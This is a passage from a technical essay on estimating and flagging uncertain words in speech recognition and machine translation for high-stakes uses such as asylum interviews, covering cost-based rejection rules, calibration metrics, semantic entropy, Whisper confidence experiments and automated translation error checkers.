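To take harm into account, start with a single word. Let p be the probability that it is wrong, L the harm if the error gets through, c the cost of checking it, and r the chance that a check corrects an error. The expected losses are:

without a flag: pL

with a flag: c + p(1 − r)L

The second is smaller, and the flag worthwhile, when

p > c / (rL)

Suppose one check counts as a loss of 1, missing the applicant's "not" counts as a loss of 500, and checks correct 80% of errors. The threshold for flagging is then 1 / (0.8 × 500), or 0.25%. In the invented interview, the recogniser gave "not" a probability of 0.43. If that probability is right, the expected loss is 215 without a flag and 44 with one.

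The recogniser might have the same 43% chance of error in choosing whether the soldiers came to "the house" or "our house". If that error would do only 2 units of harm, the threshold for flagging is 1 / (0.8 × 2), or 62.5%. The expected loss is 0.86 without a flag and 1.17 with one, so the software should not flag the word.

Published versions of Chow's rule usually express this in terms of confidence. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets the cost of a wrong answer at 1, lets the cost of rejecting vary from item to item, and has the classifier reject when its highest probability is no more than 1 minus the cost of rejecting. Dividing the cost of a check by rL puts the flagging rule in the same form. The system should then flag the "not" when its confidence is below 99.75% and "the" when its confidence is below 37.5%.

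The value of r depends on what the person checking can do. If a doctor using Nabla's tool, which deleted its recordings, caught only one error in ten, the threshold for a word with L = 500 would rise from 0.25% to 2%. At r = 0 the rule would never flag anything, yet a flag can help even when nobody can recover the word, because an official who knows it is in doubt can give it less weight. r is therefore better defined as the share of the harm that a flag prevents by any means.

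Checks can also do damage, for instance by priming an official to hear a "not" that nobody said. If a check turns a correct word into a wrong one with probability s, the threshold becomes

p > (c + sL) / ((r + s)L)

Even an s of 1% raises the threshold for L = 500 from 0.25% to about 1.5%. The threshold never falls below s / (r + s), or about 1.2% here, however large L is. High stakes therefore don't justify flagging every word when the checks are unreliable.

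### Estimating the harm

The rule needs estimates of both error and consequence, but most systems supply only the first. Geifman and El-Yaniv used risk and coverage because in many applications "meaningful costs are hard to reason". *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) raises the same objection to methods that require costs.

Without L, a system has to use one threshold for every word. Suppose it flags words with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. It will leave unflagged a drug name with a 5% chance of error and L = 500, for an expected loss of 25, although a check would have reduced that to 6. It will also flag a "the" with a 15% chance of error and L = 2, where the check uses 1 unit to save about a quarter of a unit.

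The estimate of harm doesn't have to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule only requires knowing whether a probability is above or below the threshold. Whether L is 250 or 1,000, a word with a 43% chance of error is far above it. For most words, it may be enough to sort them into "could decide the case", "could matter" and "couldn't matter". The sorting is hard because it takes knowledge of the case.

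Telling a language model what is at stake may not be enough to change its behavior. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 models questions in school maths, medicine and graduate-level science. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost up to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, while getting more than 10% wrong. Companies have since replaced several of these models, and newer ones may respond better, particularly if developers build such penalties into training.

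### Measuring whether scores are right

The rule also assumes that p is accurate. The usual test is calibration, and its most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the words into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of words that were correct, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (words in bin / all words) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

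Zero is perfect. Speech researchers also use normalised cross entropy (NCE), which *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (2020) defines as

NCE = (H₀ − H) / H₀

Here H is the average penalty for the system's scores. The penalty for a word with confidence q is −ln(q) if the word is correct and −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. H₀ is the average penalty when every word's score is the overall share of correct words. Perfect scores give an NCE of 1, and scores that do worse than that constant score give a negative value. Some researchers report H / H₀ instead, so that lower is better.

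*Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that NCE penalises confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong word with a confidence of 0.99 adds a penalty of 4.6, while one with 0.60 adds 0.9. But *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation* (2022) warns that NCE favours overconfident methods when the recogniser makes few errors, presumably because the many correct words then dominate the average.

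### Calibration without discrimination

A system can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for flagging errors. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies. Similarly, a speech recogniser that gets 95% of words right could give every word a confidence of 95%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) would be zero, but nobody could use the scores to find the wrong words.

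Finding the wrong words takes discrimination, the ability to rank them as more doubtful than the right ones. Researchers often measure it with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct word gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A system that gave every correct word 0.60 and every wrong word 0.59 would have a perfect AUROC but very poor calibration.

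Developers can often repair calibration after training by adjusting the scores, for instance lowering every 0.99 to 0.95. An adjustment that leaves the words' ranking by score unchanged can't improve discrimination. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) tested this on image classifiers. Temperature scaling, a standard adjustment, reduced the calibration error (ECE) but barely changed how well the classifiers chose which images to reject. Averaging five separately trained networks helped more, because it changed the ranking.

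Even a good AUROC can mislead if it pools easy and hard recordings. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from question answering that also applies to speech. Suppose nine of ten words are correct in a clear recording, and one of ten is correct in a noisy one. If every word in the clear recording scores 1 and every word in the noisy one scores 0, the pooled AUROC is 0.9. Within each recording it is 0.5, so an official can use the score to identify the noisy recording but not to decide which of its words to check.

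Zhou and colleagues found a milder version of this in five language models. The models' certainty was a better guide to which questions they were likely to get right than to which answers to the same question were right.

The more the harm varies between errors, the more an office needs calibration as well as discrimination. If all errors did equal harm and staff could check 50 words a day, the software would only need to rank words and flag the 50 most doubtful. Once L varies, each word has its own threshold, and the software has to compare a 1% chance of a wrong drug name with a 30% chance of a wrong "the". That comparison is unreliable if the 1% is really 10%.

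### Why averages hide pivotal words

Suppose a recogniser writes 10,000 words, all with a confidence of 99.8%, and gets 20 wrong. It is perfectly calibrated overall. But suppose 100 of the words are pivotal, each with L = 500, and 10 of the 20 errors are among them:

| Words | Number | Wrong | Stated error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal | 100 | 10 | 0.2% | 10% |
| Others | 9,900 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
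| All | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The stated error of 0.2% is just below the threshold of 0.25%, so the system flags none of the pivotal words. The ten errors result in a loss of 5,000 units. Checking all 100 pivotal words would have taken 100 units and left about two errors, for a total loss of 1,100 units.

Even if the pivotal words had their own bin, their gap of 9.8 percentage points would add only about 0.1 of a point to the ECE, because they make up just 1% of the words. Some researchers therefore also report the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin. Jia and Van hamme found that it was 20.04% for one recogniser's raw token scores, while the ECE was only 1.75%. The maximum calibration error would also miss the problem in the table, because all 10,000 words share a bin and the gap appears only when they are separated by kind.

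Ferrer and Ramos would judge the scores by the cost of the decisions they lead to, here 5,000 against 1,100, and use calibration measures only to diagnose faults during development. Rabanser and Papernot discuss a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within many subgroups as well as overall. They cite work showing that strong multicalibration is equivalent to a model being able to predict its own errors accurately. This suggests a practical check, which is to train a second model to predict which words are wrong. If it does better than the recogniser's own scores, those scores omit useful information.

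### Words and meanings

A token's probability is different from the probability that its meaning is right. Suppose translation software has written "The soldiers" and gives "took" a probability of 0.40, "seized" 0.30, "released" 0.10, and words that would start a different statement, such as "arrived", the remaining 0.20. Later it has to supply a pronoun missing from the Spanish, and gives "he" 0.60 and "she" 0.40. "Took" looks more doubtful than "he" on token probability, but the official would have understood nearly the same thing from "seized", whereas "she" could change who did what.

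Synonyms matter less in transcription because the speaker used one particular word, although the probability can still be split between "15" and "fifteen". In translation, equivalent wordings split the probability in almost every sentence.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a solution called semantic entropy. Entropy measures how widely a system spreads its probability, and is zero when one answer has all of it. Their method samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers go in the same group if each follows from the other, according to a smaller model trained to judge this. The method then adds up the probabilities in each group and computes the entropy over groups:

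SE = −Σ P(meaning) × ln P(meaning)

In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Ordinary entropy is 0.94, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". Grouping the two Paris answers reduces it to 0.33.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. It can separate answers that differ by a single letter. When asked which protein a cancer drug targets, a model sometimes gave the correct name, which ends in C, and sometimes the same name ending in D.

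However, the grouping has to suit the decision. In one case the method put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in different groups and marked a correct date as uncertain. That is a false alarm for a trivia question, but the distinction would make sense if an appeal deadline depended on the day.

Semantic entropy also can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time. If software translates "hold the kidney medicine" as "keep the kidney medicine" in all ten samples, the entropy is zero. Unimportant words still influence the score too much, as Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge.

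The score also belongs to a whole answer, and an official needs to know which word to check. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes whole outputs as often too coarse and says that a single token is "too fine to carry a meaning". Claim-Conditioned Probability works between the two. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, designed it to ignore doubt about wording and about which fact to mention next. It takes the likeliest alternatives to each word and computes

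CCP = P(same meaning) / P(same meaning or contradiction)

For "took", that gives (0.40 + 0.30) / (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10), or about 0.88. "Arrived" is excluded because it neither repeats nor contradicts the claim. "Took" now correctly looks safer than the pronoun.

For practical reasons, though, Fadeeva and colleagues fixed the score at 1 for every word on a standard list of function words, which includes "not", "he", "she", "I" and "we". This probably did little harm in their tests, which checked facts in biographies. In an asylum interview, the method would miss an "I" that became "we".

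Token scores also vary for reasons unrelated to meaning. Zhou and colleagues found that all five models assigned higher certainty to digits than to ordinary words, and to the later pieces of a word than to the first. Once a model has written the start of "hydroxyzine", the rest is mostly predictable, so the later pieces inflate the word's average score. The result for digits comes from maths and science problems, where models often copy numbers from earlier lines, so it may not hold for a dose in a noisy recording.

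### What statistical guarantees cover

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%, even if the underlying scores are poor. For the unclear word in the interview, the set might be "take" and "not". A system could flag any word whose set has more than one answer and print the alternatives.

Other methods keep the single answer and limit the error rate among the answers that the system doesn't flag. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, start with a calibration set, a sample of answers that someone has marked right or wrong. For each candidate threshold, they count the errors among the answers that would go unflagged and compute a cautious upper limit on the true error rate. They then choose the threshold that leaves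 the most answers unflagged while keeping that limit below a target. The true error rate among unflagged answers will be at or below the target with a probability of at least 95%, or whatever level the user sets. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that it can't meet the target.

Confirming a low error rate takes a lot of data. If all m words in a sample are correct, the 95% upper confidence limit b on the error rate solves (1 − b)^m = 0.05. To show that fewer than 0.25% of unflagged pivotal words are wrong, an office would have to check about 1,197 of them and find no errors. Dong and Shinnou's correction for trying several thresholds raises this to about 2,117 for ten thresholds. The formula also treats the words as independent, but words from one interview share a speaker, a microphone and a subject, so 1,197 words from three interviews are much weaker evidence than 1,197 independent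 words.

The guarantee applies to the average over everything the system accepts. Suppose 95% of accepted words come from Spanish interviews, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 5% from Pashto interviews, with an error rate of 10%. The overall rate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10%, or 0.975%. This meets a target of 1%, even though one in ten accepted words from the Pashto interviews is wrong. The error rate can also be high for a speaker with an unusual accent, or for negations, while the average meets the target.

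An office could set a separate threshold for each language or kind of word. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that separate thresholds for different classes work better than Chow's single threshold when the probabilities are inaccurate. But each language or kind of word would need its own checked sample, and the languages with the worst errors are likely to have the fewest people available to do the checking. Dong and Shinnou let the user define what counts as an error, so an office could at least count only the mistakes that would change a decision.

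The guarantee also requires future data to resemble the calibration set. An office that calibrates on clear recordings from its own interview rooms has no guarantee for a phone call from a detention centre. In Rabanser and Papernot's image experiments, the classifiers got worse at choosing which images to reject when the test images were less like the training images.

A guarantee on accepted words doesn't cover deleted ones, such as the applicant's "not", because they have no score to compare with a threshold.

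## Experiments on the model's own confidence

A rule for flagging words needs an estimate of how likely each word is to be wrong. The easiest source for that estimate is the model that produced the word. Researchers have tested estimates based on the model's probabilities, the differences between its outputs, its internal activity, and its answers when asked how sure it is.

### Whisper's probabilities in noise

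*Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* tested an English-only Whisper model on 400 sentences, each mixed with speech-like noise at 29 levels. The levels ranged from speech with ten times the power of the noise to noise with about 63 times the power of the speech. A token counted as overconfident if it was wrong but the model gave it a probability of at least 0.7. These tokens made up about 5% of the output in mild noise, 13% in heavy noise and 22% in the heaviest.

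Whisper's errors rose quickly once the noise was louder than the speech, but its probabilities fell to match. Calibration broke down only when the noise had roughly three to ten times the power of the speech. The probabilities could therefore give an official some warning of errors in an interview recorded in a noisy room, but they are least reliable on the worst recordings. The researchers removed obvious hallucinations before the analysis, so these results mostly apply to misheard words.

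The scores separated wrong tokens from correct ones poorly, even in good audio. The paper measures this with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of wrong tokens missed equals the share of correct tokens flagged. It started at around 25%. In a transcript of 1,000 tokens with 50 wrong, the system would flag about 38 of the wrong tokens and 238 of the correct ones at that threshold, so about six in seven flags would be false alarms.

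To reduce the overconfidence, the researchers used temperature scaling. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, z, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides each raw score by a number T before the conversion:

P(token) = exp(z / T) / Σ exp(z′ / T)

The sum covers the whole vocabulary. Setting T above 1 spreads the probability more evenly. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, a T of 2 changes them to about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The most likely token stays the same, so the text doesn't change.

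Developers usually apply one T to every token. Here, one small network predicted which tokens were overconfident, and another set a T for each of those. In heavy noise, this cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by 58%, from 0.086 to 0.036, and the share of overconfident tokens from 11.1% to 6.6%. The equal error rate fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%, so the scores were only slightly better at separating wrong tokens from right ones. When the noise was only somewhat louder than the speech, the method doubled the ECE from 0.038 to 0.076.

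### Information from the search

Many recognisers use beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts, extends each one, and chooses the one with the highest total score. A word can therefore end up in the transcript even though another word had a higher probability at that step. Its probability is then below 0.5 even if it is correct, so raw probabilities can be too low as well as too high.

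Jia and Van hamme trained a small model, with about 600 parameters, to correct for this. For each token, it uses the token's score and rank among the candidates, the four highest scores at that step, and the total scores of the text before and after. On audiobooks, the maximum calibration error fell from 20.04% to 4.50%, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.919 to 0.923. A version for whole words also improved calibration, but its AUROC was lower than that of the raw scores (0.899 versus 0.931), so staff with time to check only a few words would have done better with the raw scores.

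The model also needs training data that resembles the recordings it will be used on. Jia and Van hamme tested it on volunteers' recordings that differed so much from the recogniser's training data that the word error rate (WER) reached 45.8%. The ECE for words was 18.62%, not much better than the 23.84% for raw scores. After they retrained the confidence model on 20,000 recordings from the same collection, the ECE fell to 2.27% and the AUROC was 0.891, compared with 0.792 for raw scores. An asylum office could do the same, but it would first need corrected transcripts of thousands of sentences from its interviews.

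### Comparing transcripts

Another approach is to transcribe the recording twice and flag the words that differ. Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pisets* on seven Russian lectures, each 20 to 40 minutes long. They compared Whisper large-v3's transcript with one from a lighter recogniser, and with Whisper's own transcript of the same audio stretched by a third. Neither comparison was reliably better than Whisper's token probabilities at finding errors, and combining them with the probabilities didn't reliably help. Seven lectures are too few to reveal small differences.

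By flagging about 5% of the words, the system could catch 35% of the errors, not counting words that Whisper left out. Whisper's word error rate on these lectures was about 9%, so at most two-thirds of the flagged words could have been wrong. This is much better than the equal error rate in the noise experiment suggests, mainly because the system flagged only the most doubtful words and left most errors unflagged.

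Comparing transcripts can also reveal words that the first recogniser may have left out. If a second recogniser wrote "They did not take my brother" in the invented interview, the official would see that "not" might be missing from the first transcript. Bondarenko and colleagues scored only the words that Whisper had written, so their test couldn't measure how often this would happen.

They also compared ways of combining token scores into a score for a word. Taking the lowest token probability or multiplying the probabilities worked better than averaging them. That fits the earlier "hydroxyzine" example, in which two high-probability tokens hid a low-probability one. Averaging over a whole page is even worse. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) tested software that reads photographed prescriptions. In 15 photographs the software found no prescription line,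 but 11 of them still passed the confidence threshold because the rest of the page was clear.

### Signals inside the recogniser

Whisper has three built-in checks on its output: the average log-probability of the tokens, an estimate of whether anyone is speaking, and how well the text compresses, since repeated phrases compress easily. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, tested whether these could identify hallucinations in the earnings-call clips that annotators had marked for the HALAS study. They report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of errors that get a flag):

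F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier using the three checks reached an F1 of only 23.6%. Jasiński and colleagues then trained a network on the decoder's internal activity as it generated each token. On the test set, this network found 66.7% of the clips with invented words at a precision of 58.1%, for an F1 of 62.1%. A detector that also used measures of the text reached an F1 of 68.3%, but some of those measures require the correct transcript, so nobody could use it on a live interview.

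The network's precision would be much lower on ordinary recordings. The published figures imply that it also flagged about 9% of the clips without invented words. At that rate, about nine in ten of its flags would be false alarms in the AphasiaBank recordings, where Whisper invented text in 1.4% of segments. The network flags whole clips without showing which word to check. It found 59% of single-word inventions, and most of those that it and two text-based detectors all missed were small words such as "was" and "the".

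Aparin and colleagues looked for warning signs in the encoder, which processes the audio before the decoder produces any text. They trained simple classifiers on the encoder's activity and on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents this activity as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment. For Whisper large-v3, the average AUROC was 0.77 with the raw activity and 0.80 with the sparse features. For the small Whisper model, the raw activity did slightly better.

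Aparin and colleagues tested the classifiers only on recordings meant to contain no speech, so these results don't show that the encoder can reveal invented words in an interview. They also labelled a clip as a hallucination if Whisper's own filter let the output through, without checking the text, so the classifiers learned to predict the filter's decision.

### Wrong and missing words in distant speech

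Parashar and colleagues used a recogniser's internal activity to locate individual transcription errors, including missing words. They ran the same recogniser on recordings of meetings and dinner parties from distant microphones and from microphones close to each speaker. They treated differences between the two transcripts as errors that a clearer repetition would fix. If a word was missing, they labelled the next token as an error. In the invented interview, "take" would count as an error because the "not" before it was missing.

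Their detector uses the activity at the moment the recogniser writes a token and during the audio it passes over while waiting to write one, which is where a missing word would be. They compared it with entropy on four collections, setting each threshold so that 70% of flags were right:

| Recordings | Errors found by entropy | Errors found by the trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| AMI meetings | 4.0% | 32.5% |
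| NOTSOFAR-1 meetings | 6.3% | 39.4% |
| CHiME-6 dinner parties | 18.5% | 49.4% |
| DiPCo dinner parties | 11.0% | 10.0% |

The detector for the DiPCo recordings was trained on less than an hour of audio. A detector trained on the larger CHiME-6 collection found 24.4% of the DiPCo errors, so an office with few recordings might do better with a detector trained on another organization's recordings. The detector clearly adds information to the probabilities, but at this precision it missed at least half of the errors in every collection.

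Peng and colleagues tested a separate detector for missing words, which looks for stretches of speech where the recogniser wrote nothing. It found 63% of these words when part of the audio was missing, but only 22% in background noise and 21% in echoing rooms. The applicant's faint "not" is more like the noisy case, so this detector would probably miss it, though its one-in-five chance of catching the word is still better than a word score's.

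### Doubtful words in translation

Translation is harder to test because a sentence has many good translations and reviewers disagree about what is wrong. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared ten signals from inside three translation models across 12 language pairs. None of the signals needed training on marked errors. For English into Italian and Dutch, six professional editors per language corrected the translations, so the researchers could also measure how well one editor's changes predicted another's.

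The experiments used average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. A random score has an average precision equal to the share of words that are wrong.

| Model and data | Random score | Best signal from the model | One editor against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, six editors per language | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Aya23, one set of marked errors | 0.05 | 0.10 | Not measured |

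The best signal for NLLB came from running the model ten times with random parts switched off and measuring how much each word's probability varied. This signal scored close to the average editor, but that result depends on how little the editors agreed, since their scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.32. This test couldn't be run on Aya23, a large language model, for which the best signal was entropy.

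Editors also change words for style, so if one replaced "took" with "seized", the test would count "took" as an error. The signals matched the editors' changes better when the researchers counted how many of the six editors had changed each word. A useful next step would be to ask reviewers which changes affect a decision and test the signals against only those.

### Asking the model how sure it is

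Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, asked language models to rate their confidence in each word of their own translations. The models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, translated from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian, and human annotators marked the errors. A separate prompt asked for the ratings, either as a number from 0 to 1 or on a six-step scale from "very uncertain" to "very certain". The prompt didn't mention that the model had written the translation.

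For Llama3-70B, the six-step scale had an average F1 of 0.17, compared with 0.13 for entropy and 0.06 for random guessing. For Aya23, the best stated confidence and entropy both scored 0.13, and random guessing scored 0.04. All of these scores are low, partly because errors were rare, but an official would still face many false alarms or many missed errors.

Stated and internal confidence were nearly unrelated. Their highest average correlation was 0.17, where 1 means that they rank words identically. This suggests they detect different errors, so combining them could work better than using either alone, but Marashian and colleagues didn't test that.

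Two of the results are worrying for pivotal words. First, all the methods were less accurate at finding errors among function words, such as pronouns and "must", than among nouns, verbs and adjectives. Second, the models could give any score from 0 to 1 but gave only multiples of 0.1. In the worked example on costs, the system had to flag "not" whenever its confidence was below 99.75%. Scores in steps of 0.1 can't distinguish a 0.1% chance of error from a 4% chance.

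Both models date from 2024, and current models may judge their own translations better. The coarse steps are easy to check for in any new model.

### Ambiguous sentences

Sampling many translations of the same sentence can reveal that the source has two meanings. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,414 short ambiguous Chinese sentences and phrases, each paired with a similar but unambiguous one. They had several of Alibaba's Qwen models translate each sentence into English 50 times, then used semantic entropy to measure how much the translations varied in meaning.

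Semantic entropy was higher on average for the ambiguous sentences in every model, but the difference was often small. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, entropy was 1.61 for ambiguous sentences and 1.31 for the others. Training the model to follow instructions, as chat assistants are trained to do, removed most of the variation and lowered these figures to 0.44 and 0.38.

One phrase can mean either "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the first meaning in 40% of its translations and the second in 42%. The instruction-trained version gave the first meaning every time, and the larger Qwen2.5-14B, also instruction-trained, gave the second every time. Sampling either instruction-trained model alone would have missed the ambiguity, but comparing the two would have exposed it.

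Comparing models doesn't expose an ambiguity when they all tend toward the same reading. For a sentence that could mean "it protects the weak" or "it's the weak who protect", all eight models in the comparison gave the first meaning in at least 92% of their translations, and none produced the second. The first is much more common in ordinary language. If an applicant meant the second, neither sampling nor comparison with another model would be likely to reveal the mistake.

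Spread among sampled translations was a weaker sign for sentences with missing information or unclear pronouns. Mo and colleagues suggest that English translations can often leave an unclear pronoun unclear. This ambiguity is harder to keep when a Spanish speaker omits the pronoun, so their result doesn't show whether sampling would catch that case.

They also asked models directly which of two sentences was more ambiguous. On the same Chinese pairs, the models answered correctly 51% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reasoning step by step usually helped. In one case, though, Qwen3-32B identified both meanings of a phrase but labeled it unambiguous on the grounds that one meaning was more natural. A translation system should instead report both meanings and leave the choice to someone who can ask the speaker.

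### Access to the scores

Anyone who runs Whisper on their own computer can read the probability of every token. For years, Amazon's and Google's speech services have given developers a confidence score for each word. Marashian and colleagues note that closed language models also often return token probabilities and the likeliest alternatives, which is enough to estimate entropy. Customers of a closed service can't use methods that rely on the model's internal activity, so the vendor would have to build them in.

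Users don't necessarily see the confidence scores that developers can get. Google Translate, which the trooper used in the Kansas search, shows a translation without a confidence score for each word. A doctor could get stated confidence without special access by asking any chatbot which words it is unsure of. Of these signals, stated confidence has the least evidence for use in interviews and consultations, because Marashian and colleagues tested it on general written text.

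### Errors that stay confident

The signals differ in which of the three sources of doubt they can catch:

| Signal | Unclear sound | Ambiguous source | Gap in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | Some errors, fewer in heavy noise | Little, if the model prefers one meaning | Few errors in clean audio |
| Two transcripts of the same audio | Some errors | No, both can be accurate | Possibly, if the second recogniser knows the word |
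| Detector trained on internal activity | Usually more than entropy | Not tested | More than entropy in most tests |
| Stated confidence | Not tested | Near chance without reasoning | Not tested separately |
| Spread of sampled translations | No, it uses only text | Some, mainly in base models | No, if the model repeats its mistake |

Model probabilities are particularly poor at revealing errors on unfamiliar words in clear recordings. Peng and colleagues tested entropy on clean recordings of financial calls, with a threshold that flagged about 4% of correct words. Entropy caught 24% of the wrong words, while a detector trained on this kind of error caught 58%. For speakers with a range of accents, with a threshold that flagged about 1% of correct words, entropy caught 13% and the detector 39%. But entropy did better on one set of spoken instructions that wasn't in the detector's training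 data, catching 75% of the errors while the detector caught 44%.

The result for accented speakers is the most relevant to asylum interviews. Even the trained detector missed six in ten wrong words in their transcripts.

Finding the cause of an error is harder than finding the error. Peng and colleagues trained another detector to identify what had gone wrong with the audio. It recognised clean audio and missing audio well, but its F1 was only 16% for noise and 7% for echo. Asking the speaker a question often helped even when the system had the wrong cause, and the conversation then removed about 60% as many errors as when it had the right one. Errors that the system failed to flag did more harm, because it never asked about them.

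Parashar and colleagues' method misses homophone errors by design, because its detector learns only from errors that disappear in a clearer recording. Every signal in the table can miss common mistranslations, such as "keep" for "hold" in the instruction about kidney medicine. To catch that error, a checker needs knowledge that the translation model lacks or didn't use.

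## Experiments with separate error checkers

A separate program can compare a translation with its source and look for mistakes that the translation model makes with high confidence, such as translating "hold" as "keep" in the instruction about kidney medicine. It has to work without a correct translation for reference, because an office that already had one wouldn't need a machine translation.

### Scoring a sentence

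Quality estimation (QE) predicts how good a translation is using only the source and the translation. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from text in many languages, then train it on translations that people have rated. The model then gives each new translation a numerical score. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2025 contest for checkers at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). In one of its examples, an Italian sentence meaning "We don't speak Italian" is mistranslated as "I don't speak Spanish!" and gets a score of 25%.

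An official can't tell from the score which word to check. The score can also weight errors in a way that doesn't suit her decision. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a common rating scheme, a translation generally loses five points for a major error and one for a minor error. A translation that reverses the applicant's statement about her brother could therefore score the same as one with five clumsy phrases.

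### Marking the wrong words

Other checkers mark error spans, the words they predict are wrong. The best-known is xCOMET, which outputs a sentence score and a list of spans, each labelled with a severity. Its developers trained it on errors that annotators marked under MQM, and its largest version has 10.7 billion parameters.

*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes GemSpanEval, a Google error checker built on the open model Gemma 3. It writes out the wrong words in a translation instead of labelling each token. If a Spanish sentence contains "no" twice and only one is wrong, the output has to include the neighbouring words to identify the wrong one.

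When a translation omits a word, there is no text to mark, so AIP, another WMT25 entry, puts an empty tag where the word should be. If a Spanish translation left out "no", the tag would go in front of "se llevaron a mi hermano" ("they took my brother").

The checkers did poorly at WMT25. Lavie and colleagues used F1 to compare each checker's marks with a human annotator's. GemSpanEval did best, averaging 13.5% across 16 language pairs. A second human annotator averaged 47.5% on the 14 pairs that had one, but only about 12% for English to Japanese and English to Chinese.

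These figures are a weak guide to performance on pivotal words because the contest counted characters. A 300-character passage in the wrong dialect counted 150 times as much as an unwanted "no". *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) recommends giving every error equal weight, with partial credit for imprecise marks. If the annotator marks "no" and the checker marks "no se llevaron", the checker gets full credit for recall but only 2/14 for precision, because 12 of its 14 characters are outside the error.

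They also found that scoring each passage separately and averaging the results favors checkers that flag few errors. Many passages contain no errors, and a checker that flags nothing in them gets a perfect score. When the researchers randomly deleted some of their checkers' flags, the average scores rose.

### The newest checkers

Results depend heavily on the languages, the annotators and the age of the models. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations, then used Claude to merge reports from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

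| Test | Best checker (F1) | Human annotators (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Perrella and colleagues, English–German, 2022 data | 31.1% | 41.3% and 43.6% |
| Perrella and colleagues, Chinese–English, 2023 data | 40.0% | 39.8% and 42.1% |
| Popov and colleagues, English–Russian | 52.1% | 45.5% |

The scores in different rows aren't directly comparable. Popov and colleagues counted a mark as correct if it overlapped the error by even a single character, a method that Perrella and colleagues criticise because it favours long marks. Popov and colleagues also tested other ways of matching marks to errors.

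The combined checker found 82% of the serious errors that an expert had marked, while another expert found 65%. This is the strongest result for a checker of written translations. The checker cost about 17 cents a passage, compared with $4.89 for an expert. But the 82% includes serious errors that the checker marked as minor. To find those, a reviewer would have to look at all the checker's marks, 54% of which matched no error in the expert's annotations. If she looked only at the marks labelled serious, about 71% would be right, but she would miss the serious errors marked as minor.

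False alarms may be more common in other languages. For English into Italian, only 10.5% of the combined checker's marks matched the annotations, probably in part because those annotators had marked few errors. The checker still found 78.5% of the serious errors, compared with 37.2% for a second annotator.

In 2026, WMT added the simpler task of deciding whether a passage needs any correction. Under the WMT (2026) rules, a passage is error-free if annotators score it at 85 or more and mark no errors. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an entry that runs GPT-4.1-mini three times, merges the results, and calls a passage error-free if no error remains. An office could use such a label to decide which passages a translator can skip. The serious mistake would then be to label a flawed passage error-free, because nobody would look at it again.

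### Critical errors

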